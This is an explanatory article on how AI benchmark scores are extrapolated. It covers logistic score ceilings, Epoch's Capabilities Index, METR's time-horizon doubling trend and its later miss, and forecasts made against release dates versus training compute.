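# Extrapolating AI benchmark scores: time or compute, steady or accelerating

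## Benchmark scores, capability scales and the meaning of linear and exponential

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. A model's benchmark score is the share of those tasks that it gets right, from 0% to 100%. Developers and outside groups run the same benchmarks on successive models, which produces a dated record of progress. Forecasters plot the best results so far, fit a curve to them and extend it to predict future scores.

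Extrapolating benchmark scores can help AI developers prepare safety precautions in time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, note that many leading developers have committed to choosing their precautions according to measured capabilities. To have the precautions ready, a developer needs some idea of when a capability will arrive. Yet forecasters who start from much the same results reach very different dates. Part of the trouble is vocabulary. One forecaster may call AI progress linear and another exponential, and both can be right about the same models, because the shape of the trend depends on what the vertical axis measures.

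### Why a score cannot keep rising

Benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, and errors in a benchmark can make the highest achievable score lower still. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, a page from a research institute that collects benchmark results, gives an error rate of 43% for the first three tiers of the original FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Even a perfect model could have matched the official answers on only about 57% of them. Scores often have a floor too, since guessing on multiple-choice questions with four options gives 25% on average.

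A benchmark is saturated once the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI estimates that this usually takes one to three years, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that some benchmarks last only months. Scores near the bottom of the range are equally uninformative. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice papers for an American mathematics competition. A better model could score only a little higher on GSM8K, and a much worse one could score about the same on OTIS Mock AIME.

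Between the two ends the score usually follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that rises slowly, then almost in a straight line, then levels off at a ceiling. The standard form is

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

which is 50% at x = 0 and approaches 0% and 100% on either side without reaching them.

A hypothetical example shows how this affects forecasts. Suppose a model's ability rises by one unit a year, and its score is the logistic function of (ability − benchmark difficulty). A forecaster who has seen only the scores for years 1 and 2 extrapolates them by either adding the same number of points each year or multiplying by the same factor.

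| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Actual score | Straight line from years 1 and 2 | Exponential from years 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | −1 | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 42% | about 60% |
| 4 | 1 | 73% | 57% | over 100% |
| 5 | 2 | 88% | 72% | over 100% |

The straight line is too low by 8 points in year 3 and by 16 in years 4 and 5. The exponential is too high in year 3 and passes 100%, an impossible score, in year 4. A straight line can also be too high. A forecaster who starts from years 3 and 4, with 50% and 73%, gets 96% for year 5 and 119% for year 6, while the actual scores are 88% and 95%. Ability rose by one unit a year throughout, and the errors come entirely from the bend in the scoring curve.

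Converting scores to log-odds undoes the bend. If p is the score as a fraction, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). This turns 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88% back into −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a straight line through the first two correctly predicts the rest. The conversion works well only in the middle of the range. A move from 50% to 51% changes the log-odds by 0.04, but a move from 98% to 99% changes them by 0.7, so a few wrongly marked answers near 100% can look like most of a year's progress. A forecaster who wants a long record therefore needs more than one benchmark, or a different kind of measurement.

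### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks into one scale. Its method comes from educational testing, where item response theory lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. Ho and colleagues, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, applied the idea to 38 benchmarks and 179 models, with 1,324 scores in all. The index has grown since: Epoch AI now lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. The formula is the logistic curve again, with three unknowns:

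score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores climb as C passes D. The more widely a benchmark's questions vary in difficulty, the shallower its slope.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML, and a model with an ECI of 150 should score 72% and 59%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. The same advance in capability can therefore raise scores much more on one benchmark than on another.

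Epoch AI can join benchmarks into one scale because some models have been tested on several of them. GPT-4, for example, was tested on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, and its two scores show roughly how much harder the second is. With enough overlaps like this, Epoch AI can place an early model tested only on easy benchmarks on the same scale as a late model tested only on hard ones. It fits every C, D and α together and excludes models with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, the range where scores are most informative.

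The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. The formula uses only the difference C − D, so adding 50 to every capability and difficulty does not change the predictions. Nor does doubling them all and halving every slope. Epoch AI fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025). An ECI score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. According to Epoch AI, a 10-point gain is meant to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, which has no maximum.

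Epoch fits the ECI without using dates or computing budgets, so if the ECI of the best models rises in a straight line over time, that line is not built into the method. But one number per model is a simplification, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. They found that Claude models did better than their capability estimate implied on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests the interpretation of images. The index can therefore move when developers change what they train for, if the mix of benchmarks favours the change. Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI, with internal benchmarks and models added, and its values are not comparable point for point with Epoch's.

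### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, also avoids the ceiling on scores, by measuring a task's difficulty as the time people need to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take a person about a second. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script, a nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to speed up a financial testing tool by writing custom code for a graphics processor. METR paid professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. Its researchers estimated the times for the rest. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times.

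The calculation has two steps. METR first fits a logistic curve for each model separately, with success on the vertical axis and the logarithm of human task time on the horizontal one:

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here t is the time that the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If β = 1 and the logarithms are natural, the odds of success are h divided by t. A model with a one-hour horizon then has odds of four to one (an 80% chance) on a 15-minute task, even odds on a one-hour task, and odds of one to four (a 20% chance) on a four-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

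METR then plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the horizon's doubling time. If the natural logarithm rises by 1 a year, the horizon grows 2.7-fold each year and doubles about every eight months.

A time horizon does not measure how long a model can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An eight-hour horizon also does not mean that a model can do any work that takes a person a day, because the test tasks are self-contained, come mostly from software, and give the human no more background than a new hire would have.

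Time horizons have no upper limit, but METR can measure them only as far as its tasks allow. It needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it passes, and none of the roughly 230 tasks in its current suite is longer than 30 hours (METR, 2026). METR therefore calls values above 16 hours unreliable. Estimates become more uncertain as models approach the limit of the suite, which restricts forecasters much as the maximum score on a single benchmark does. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR's choice of statistics also matters more for long horizons. When it corrected a mistake in the curve fit in March 2026, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

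METR's approach also resembles item response theory, but it bases difficulty on human performance, whereas Epoch infers difficulty from the results of AI models. The two scales still agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line relating their capability estimate to the logarithm of the time horizon and obtained an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. But Epoch now uses METR's time horizons as an input to the ECI, so some of the current agreement is built in.

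### One history, three curves

That correspondence allows one history to be shown on all three scales. Suppose the ECI of the best model rises by 10 points a year, so that its time horizon, initially five minutes, doubles twice a year. This pace is invented for illustration. The last column gives the model's expected score on a benchmark with the difficulty and slope that Epoch reports for ARC-AGI.

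| Year | ECI | 50% time horizon | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125.4 | 5 minutes | 1% |
| 1 | 135.4 | 20 minutes | 11% |
| 2 | 145.4 | 1 hour 20 minutes | 50% |
| 3 | 155.4 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 89% |
| 4 | 165.4 | 21 hours 20 minutes | 99% |

The same progress is a straight line on the ECI and an exponential in hours of working time, with more hours added in the last year than in all the earlier years together. Raw scores follow an S-curve that seems to take off in year 2 and stall in year 4.

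Real models show the same effect less neatly. On OTIS Mock AIME, Epoch records 1% for GPT-4 in March 2023, 73% for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 87% for GPT-5 in August 2025, the last two at a medium reasoning setting. The gain per month fell by about half, from 3.4 points to 1.8, which on its own would suggest that progress was slowing. Over the same two intervals, however, the rise in the ECI in that data set sped up, from 15 points in 21 months to 9 points in under eight, and the time horizons that Lee cites went from 4 minutes to 40 minutes to 3 hours.

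A trend is steady when it is a straight line on the ECI or on the logarithm of the time horizon. A steady trend in the time horizon has a constant doubling time, so the horizon itself grows exponentially. Epoch AI likewise takes the logarithm of METR's figures before looking for changes of pace.

A trend is accelerating when its slope on those same scales keeps rising, as when the horizon takes six months to double, then five, then four. Forecasters call such growth superexponential. A trend is flattening when its slope keeps falling, as when doublings take six months, then eight, then ten. A raw score that levels off near 100% is saturating, which is not evidence that the underlying trend is flattening.

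In an intermediate case, a fitted line changes slope once, at a date that statisticians call a breakpoint, and is straight on both sides of it. If the slope increases, progress is faster after the breakpoint but steady at the new rate. A forecaster who expects further increases in the slope is making an assumption that is not part of the fitted line.

All these definitions require equal steps on the scale to be equal steps in capability. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) denies that any existing measure meets that condition.

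### What forecasters dispute

Forecasters disagree about what to plot on the horizontal axis. METR plots its results against release dates. Others prefer training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, because they regard compute, unlike the passage of time, as a cause of progress. Raw compute leaves out improvements in method, so some use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms and data since a reference date. Ho and colleagues estimate that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same capability. On that estimate, a model trained with 10^25 operations one year after the reference date counts as 6 × 10^25 operations of effective compute, and a model trained with the same number of operations a year later counts as 36 × 10^25.

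As long as compute grows by the same factor every year, its logarithm rises linearly with time, so extrapolating scores against time or against the logarithm of compute gives similar forecasts. The forecasts diverge when the growth rate of compute changes. A line fitted against time does not adjust for that change, and Ho and colleagues say their own extrapolation does not account for what drives the trend.

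Forecasters also disagree about whether the trend is steady, accelerating or flattening. The record is short, and curves that nearly match over the past can diverge widely over the next few years. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's results, finds that four different shapes fit them equally well but give different forecasts. Because a good fit to past data does not settle which curve to extend, forecasters also consider causes, such as whether AI systems will speed up AI research or whether some input will run short.

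The remaining dispute is over what forecasters can infer from recent gains on certain tasks. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, which Epoch AI counts as the first reasoning models. Developers train a reasoning model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correctly solving problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. Epoch AI finds that the ECI began to climb faster in 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and developers turned to reinforcement learning.

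Lee describes most benchmark tasks as well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, and contrasts them with workplaces where goals shift and colleagues may not agree on whether a job was done well. If gains from the new training carry over to such work, the steeper slope is evidence about AI progress in general; otherwise, it mainly reflects progress on tasks that suit the training. Even on easily verified tasks, one increase in slope does not establish that more will follow. METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index behind the estimate measures easily verified tasks and may overstate the real improvement.

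## The case for a straight line against time

The simplest forecast extends a straight line on a plot of the ECI, or of the logarithm of the time horizon, against calendar time. Forecasters who use it expect a straight line because of how the inputs to AI development grow.

### From growing inputs to a steady trend

Developers spend more on training every year, each dollar buys more computing, and better algorithms get more out of that computing. If each of these inputs grows by a roughly constant factor a year, so does their product, effective compute. The argument also assumes that capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so that every tenfold increase adds the same number of points. If C is capability and E is effective compute, then

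C = a + b log₁₀ E.

When E grows by the same factor g every year, C rises by b log₁₀ g every year, so C plotted against time is a straight line.

There are rough figures for both assumptions. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that training compute for large runs doubles about every nine months, or grows about 2.5-fold a year. They also cite earlier studies that found an approximately straight-line relation between performance and the logarithm of compute. If algorithms add the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimate, effective compute would grow about 15-fold a year. A trend of 14 ECI points a year would then mean about 12 points for every tenfold increase in effective compute. The estimates cover different periods, so this calculation is only an illustration.

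The trend can stay straight even if some inputs grow more slowly, as long as the product of all the inputs keeps growing at the same rate. Kwa and colleagues expect limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, but they also expect developers to partly offset this by investing more in algorithms.

Dates are also more practical for forecasters, because developers announce when they release a model but most no longer disclose how much compute they used to train it. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10^25 operations, with a range from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, Epoch AI says only that the figure very likely exceeded 10^25.

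### METR's seven-month doubling

METR's 2025 trend line is the best known of this kind. Kwa and colleagues fitted it to 12 frontier models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. The 50% time horizon rose from about two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. On the fitted line, the horizon doubles every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240 days. The line's R² is at least 0.96, so release dates alone account for nearly all the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

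Growth by a constant number of minutes a year fitted poorly, and so did a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date. Kwa and colleagues also considered a double exponential, in which the logarithm of the horizon grows exponentially. That curve includes the steady trend as a special case, so it can always fit at least as well, but with only 12 models its extra parameters could easily fit noise. They rejected a logistic curve for the horizon because its early part looks like an exponential and the data did not show where it might level off. The high R² is therefore evidence against constant growth in minutes and against the hyperbola, but it does not rule out a gentle acceleration or a later plateau.

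The line did hold when METR tested it on earlier models. In exploratory work, METR had tested only models from 2023 onwards, on its longer tasks. It then wrote 66 very short tasks to measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 too. The doubling time was 172 days for the 2023 to 2025 models on the longer tasks and 207 days for the full record, a difference within the margin of error. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses a larger set of tasks for the models since 2023. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days with both the old and the new tasks, though the points lay slightly less close to a line.

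METR trusts the slope more than any one model's horizon. If its sample of tasks is too easy, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the slope barely changes. The slope also matters more to a long-range forecast. Kwa and colleagues give the example of o1, whose 39-minute horizon is eight doublings short of a working month (167 hours). At 218 days per doubling, reaching a month would take 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the forecast date would be 0.6 years later, whereas a doubling time twice as long would make it 4.8 years later.

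From the full record, Kwa and colleagues projected a one-month horizon for about mid-2029, with an 80% interval roughly two years wide. That interval excludes future changes in the trend and differences between the test tasks and real work, which they considered the larger sources of uncertainty. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* stresses those differences, using a comparison to manufacturing. The cost of many products falls at a predictable rate as production grows, but wind turbines get cheaper more slowly than transistors. AI could likewise improve steadily at many kinds of work, but much more slowly at some than at software.

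### Epoch's line with one breakpoint

Epoch AI also found a steady trend on the ECI, but with one change of slope. It took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. It then tried 5,000 possible breakpoints, and 8 April 2024 gave the closest fit. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The two-slope fit has an R² of 0.965.

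A line with a breakpoint will always fit at least as well as one without, so Epoch AI compared them on AIC and BIC, two statistics that penalise extra parameters and on which lower values are better. The line with a breakpoint scored 43.6 on AIC and 47.0 on BIC, while the straight line scored 48.8 and 50.4. When Epoch resampled the record-setting models 2,000 times, the line with a breakpoint scored better on AIC in 90% of the samples and on BIC in about 80%. That is fairly good evidence of a change in pace. But Epoch did not test a smoothly accelerating curve, so the results don't show whether the slope changed all at once or gradually.

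The timing of the change is less certain than the change itself. The 90% interval for the breakpoint runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the later slope could be 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one. Epoch connects the change with the first reasoning models, which came out just after that interval. The same method applied to METR's time horizons gives a 40% increase in slope in October 2024, a date that fits this explanation better.

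In September 2026, Epoch AI published a second analysis, which separates models by type instead of looking for a date. Scores rose by 14 points a year among the 13 record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, compared with 6 points a year among the 10 record-setting models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. In September 2024 the line for reasoning models was nearly 5 points above the other, so their arrival brought a jump in level as well as a steeper slope. Epoch counts every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so the slower line has no data after that month.

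The 13 reasoning models lie close to their line. The largest gap is a little over 2 points, for GPT-5 Pro in October 2025. The three latest models are all 0.3 to 1.6 points above the line, but each score is uncertain by about 3 points either way, so these gaps are too small to establish a further increase in slope.

A forecaster can accept the April 2024 breakpoint and still hold the straight-line position, as long as the forecast extends the latest slope unchanged. The forecaster can attribute the 2024 increase in slope to one new training method. The latest slope may not last, and *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

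But if breakpoints are allowed, a forecaster can explain away any missed forecast by adding one afterwards, and the fitted line doesn't show when the next one will come. The position can be tested only if the forecaster fixes the slope in advance and compares it with later models' scores.

### How the lines did on later models

METR's slope fails this test. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, on 24 February 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 346 days later, on 5 February 2026. With a doubling time of 207 days, that is 1.67 doublings, so the line gives a horizon of about 3.2 hours. METR measured about 12 hours. On METR's slope, models would not have reached 12 hours until March 2027, 13 months after the release of Opus 4.6.

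Uncertainty in the forecast's inputs does not explain the whole gap. The table changes one input at a time. The longer starting horizon is the upper end of METR's interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Epoch's copy of the data. The 143-day doubling time is what Kwa and colleagues found for 2024 models alone.

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Forecast for 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 207 days | 3.2 hours |
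| 60 minutes | 166 days (fast end of METR's interval) | 4.2 hours |
| 93 minutes | 207 days | 5.0 hours |
| 60 minutes | 143 days | 5.4 hours |

The main forecast is below METR's entire interval for Claude Opus 4.6 (5 to 66 hours), as is the forecast that uses the fastest slope in METR's 2025 interval. A forecast that starts from a horizon of 93 minutes just reaches the lower end. But errors in METR's measurements tend to push all models in the same direction, so METR is unlikely to have measured the early horizon as much too short and the later one as much too long.

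The miss is strong evidence that the average pace since 2019 was too slow to use for forecasts beyond early 2025. The size of the miss is much less certain. In METR (2026), one of the time-horizon researchers warns that many readers treat its values as more precise than they are. If Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon were 5 hours, it would be about four months ahead of the old line instead of 13.

The miss isn't evidence against straight lines in general either, because a line that steepened once in 2024 would also have risen above the older trend. Kwa and colleagues had already pointed out in 2025 that o3 lay above their trend and that progress might have sped up. They added that a one-month horizon could come in 2027 or even late 2026 if the pace of 2024 and 2025 continued, but they had little confidence in that faster slope because it rested on only seven models.

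Claude Fable 5 provides a test of the steeper ECI slope, because Epoch's first analysis used no model released after December 2025. Starting from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.1 in November 2025, a slope of 15.5 points a year gives 161.7 for 9 June 2026, the day Claude Fable 5 came out. It scored 162.5. The slope from before April 2024 would have given 157.7. The steeper slope was therefore accurate to within a point, but seven months is a short period, and a gently accelerating curve would have given almost the same value.

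Readers can later check the forecast from Epoch's second line, which reaches 169.9 at the end of 2026, with a 90% prediction interval from 166.2 to 176.3.

### Trend lines against expert judgement

A missed forecast counts against trend lines only if another method does better. The usual alternative is to ask people who know the field.

In 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his group commissioned professional forecasts of the best benchmark scores for June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the forecasters expected about 13%, and the best model reached about 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, they expected about 57%, and the result was about 68%. The benchmarks were then too new for a fair comparison with trend lines. But the odds of a correct answer on MATH were about seven times what the forecasters had expected, which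 shows that informed judgement can miss by far more than METR's slope did on a comparable scale.

For time horizons, we can compare forecasters' judgement directly with a trend line. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among AI experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) and 3 among members of the public.

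These answers are very close to METR's earlier trend line. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. When the survey opened, 255 days remained in the year, enough for 1.25 doublings, which would bring the horizon to 3.6 hours. The panel may not have calculated this, but its expert medians imply about the same pace as the average since 2019.

On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its results, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The record had passed the public's median forecast and nearly reached the experts' with more than seven months of the year left. A doubling time of 143 days would have given 5.2 hours for the end of the year, so the steeper line at least left room for further progress. Its accuracy can't be judged until the year is over.

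Even people who follow the measurements closely have been too cautious. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisits a METR employee's own forecasts for 2026, made when the longest 50% horizon was about five hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Within about a month, the employee considered the software engineering forecasts much too conservative.

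Forecasters err in both directions. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which reviews a forecasting survey for 2025, scores on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench rose faster than the combined forecast. But one participant had expected too much progress on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and two others had expected too much on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research.

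The record therefore gives little reason to prefer unaided judgement to a trend line. It gives more reason to distrust a slope averaged over many years, whether calculated or intuitive. A calculated slope has the advantage of being explicit, so anyone can see which assumption failed.

### The objection that time causes nothing

Critics object that a line against release dates describes a correlation and leaves out the causes of progress, which are more compute and better methods. Pimpale and colleagues concede that a release date has no inherent influence on performance, but suggest that it works as a combined measure of compute and algorithmic progress, especially for frontier models, because the two have tended to grow together over time.

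Training compute alone covers only part of this. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, was trained with about 5 × 10^26 operations, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August, with about 6.6 × 10^25. Grok 4 used nearly eight times as much compute, yet its time horizon in METR's data is shorter, at 110 minutes against 137 for GPT-5. Both compute figures are rough, but the release dates, one month apart, are a better guide to how close the two models' time horizons were.

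Pimpale and colleagues compared release date and compute as predictors of benchmark scores more systematically, using 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted their formulas to the oldest group and predicted the next, then added that group to the data and repeated. Some formulas used a logistic curve to predict the benchmark score directly from the release date or the logarithm of compute. Others first used a straight line to predict the model's general ability, then a logistic curve to convert ability into a score.

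One measure of general ability was the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and choose the better one. The other, PC-1, is a single number that summarises a model's results on many benchmarks. The table gives the typical error (the root mean square) in predicting frontier scores, in percentage points.

| Method | From training compute | From release date |
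|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Dates did slightly worse than compute in the direct method but better in the other two, one of which was the most accurate of all. This supports fitting a straight line to general ability over time and converting ability into a score, which has a ceiling, only in the last step.

Few of the 38 models in the test were at the frontier, so the errors are uncertain. The compute figures also cover only pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. Compute might have predicted scores better if the figures had included reinforcement learning and the compute that a reasoning model uses while it answers.

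Dates also lost their advantage when Pimpale and colleagues tested all the models, not just those at the frontier. In this separate test, they used either dates or compute in place of a general-ability score, and the typical error was 10.2 points with compute and 14.6 with dates. This fits the argument about inputs. Developers release small, cheap models alongside their largest ones, so release date is a poor guide to the resources behind an ordinary model. Dates track the inputs well only at the frontier, where developers use close to the most compute and the best methods available.

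The reply to the objection therefore holds only for frontier models, and only while their inputs keep growing at the same combined rate. If that growth slows, a straight line against time will give forecasts that are too high.

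## The case for extrapolating against training compute

Forecasters who expect compute growth to change can fit capability to the logarithm of training compute rather than to the date. They then separately forecast how much compute developers will use each year and read the corresponding capability off the fitted curve.

The main argument for this method is that more compute makes models more capable, while time alone does not. Developers can improve on a model by training a larger one on more data, which takes more compute. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, points to a natural experiment. In 2024 Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A trend line based on release dates would predict nearly the same score for all eight. Meta's methods probably changed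 little in that time, so the differences between the models' scores mostly reflect extra compute.

Forecasters can also see part of the future supply of compute, because companies order chips and start building data centres long before they train models on them. A fit against compute does not assume any particular rate of compute growth. If developers take two years instead of one to increase compute tenfold, the next model arrives later but should still fall on the same curve.

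### Predicting scores from compute

The approach goes back largely to David Owen's 2023 study for Epoch AI, *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* Owen collected results for 36 model sizes from 11 architectures on MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of language tasks. The largest model used about 100,000 times as much compute as the smallest.

Raw compute is a slightly unfair measure, because some developers divide it badly between a larger model and more training data. Owen corrected for this with a scaling law, a formula that researchers have fitted to many training runs:

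L = L₀ + a/N^p + b/D^q.

L is the model's loss (its average error in predicting text), N is its number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. Training takes about 6ND operations. Owen calculated each model's loss, then found the least compute that would reach the same loss with the best choice of N and D. He fitted a logistic curve to the benchmark scores as a function of this "scaled compute."

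Owen tested the method by holding back the results of the largest models and predicting them from the smaller ones. The average error in the overall score was 6 percentage points for predictions across a tenfold increase in compute, and it grew for larger increases. A tenfold increase takes about 18 months if compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and a 6-point error is respectable for a forecast that long.

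Individual tasks were harder to predict. The error was below 10% on more than half of the BIG-Bench tasks but far higher on some others, especially multiple-choice tasks. The method also requires that models have already made some progress, because scores near the floor contain little information about where the steep part of the curve will begin.

A forecast based on training compute doesn't give a date. Epoch AI expected models to pass the human level of 80% on BIG-Bench at around 6 × 10^25 operations of scaled compute, with about a 90% chance that they would do so by 5 × 10^26. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year, developers would need about 17 months to get from the first figure to the second.

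Pimpale and colleagues compared forecasts based on release dates with forecasts based on compute. Compute did slightly better in the direct method and worse in the two-step methods, which seems to weaken the case for using it, but their test could hardly have revealed the main advantage claimed for compute. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, and compute and release dates had risen together throughout the data. Among frontier models, Elo ratings and PC-1 scores both lay close to a straight line when plotted against either dates or the logarithm of compute, with an R² above 0.91 in all four cases. A forecaster therefore cannot tell from these data which input to trust once the two stop rising together.

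However, when Pimpale and colleagues tested all 38 models in the same study, the typical error was 10.2 points with compute, compared with 8.0 with Elo ratings and 6.8 with PC-1. Models trained with similar compute evidently differ in ability, and better training methods are an obvious reason. Forecasters therefore usually use effective compute, which also accounts for improvements in software.

### What a slowdown would do to the ECI

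If capability rises by b points for every tenfold increase in effective compute, the yearly gain is

b × (log₁₀ f + log₁₀ s),

where f and s are the factors by which compute and software efficiency grow in a year.

In 2024, after roughly tripling its collection of compute estimates, Epoch AI recommended using 4 to 5 for f, which is higher than the 2.5-fold growth in the earlier study that Pimpale and colleagues cite. Ho and colleagues' central estimate for s is 6.

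Suppose that each year compute grows fivefold, software efficiency grows sixfold, and the ECI rises by 15 points. Effective compute then grows 30-fold a year. Since log₁₀ 30 is about 1.48, each tenfold increase in effective compute corresponds to about 10 ECI points.

Suppose compute growth falls to twofold a year. If software efficiency still improves sixfold, effective compute grows 12-fold and the ECI rises by about 11 points a year. Progress slows by only a quarter because software was contributing more than half of it.

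Software progress might slow too, since researchers need compute to test new methods. On a logarithmic scale, twofold growth is 43% of fivefold growth. If software progress slows in the same proportion, then each year software efficiency improves only about 2.2-fold, effective compute grows 4.3-fold, and the ECI rises by about 6.5 points.

| Assumption | Growth of effective compute | ECI gain in one year | ECI gain in three years |
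|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 5×, software 6× | 30× | 15 | 45 |
| Compute 2×, software 6× | 12× | 11 | 33 |
| Compute 2×, software slows in proportion | 4.3× | 6.5 | 19 |

A forecast that kept extending the old line against time would be 12 to 26 points too high after three years. For comparison, GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 24 points apart.

### Why software might slow along with compute

The case for a proportional slowdown comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that a model's time horizon depends only on its effective compute, and that software improves according to a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

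dS/dt ∝ S^(1−β) X^λ.

S is the software factor in effective compute, and X is the compute that researchers spend on experiments. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. The growth rate of software is proportional to X^λ / S^β. If X stopped growing, software progress would slow toward zero as S rose. For software to grow at a constant rate, X^λ has to rise as fast as S^β, so software grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute.

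Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of a developer's research compute. The growth rate of the time horizon is then

γ × (1 + λ/β) × the growth rate of research compute,

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. If γ is constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, and a seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months.

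Whether γ is constant is partly an empirical question. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and compute both grew at roughly steady rates, which implies a constant γ. That inference depends on the model being right, so Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the training methods were nearly the same and only the compute differed, so the logarithm of the horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope in both families.

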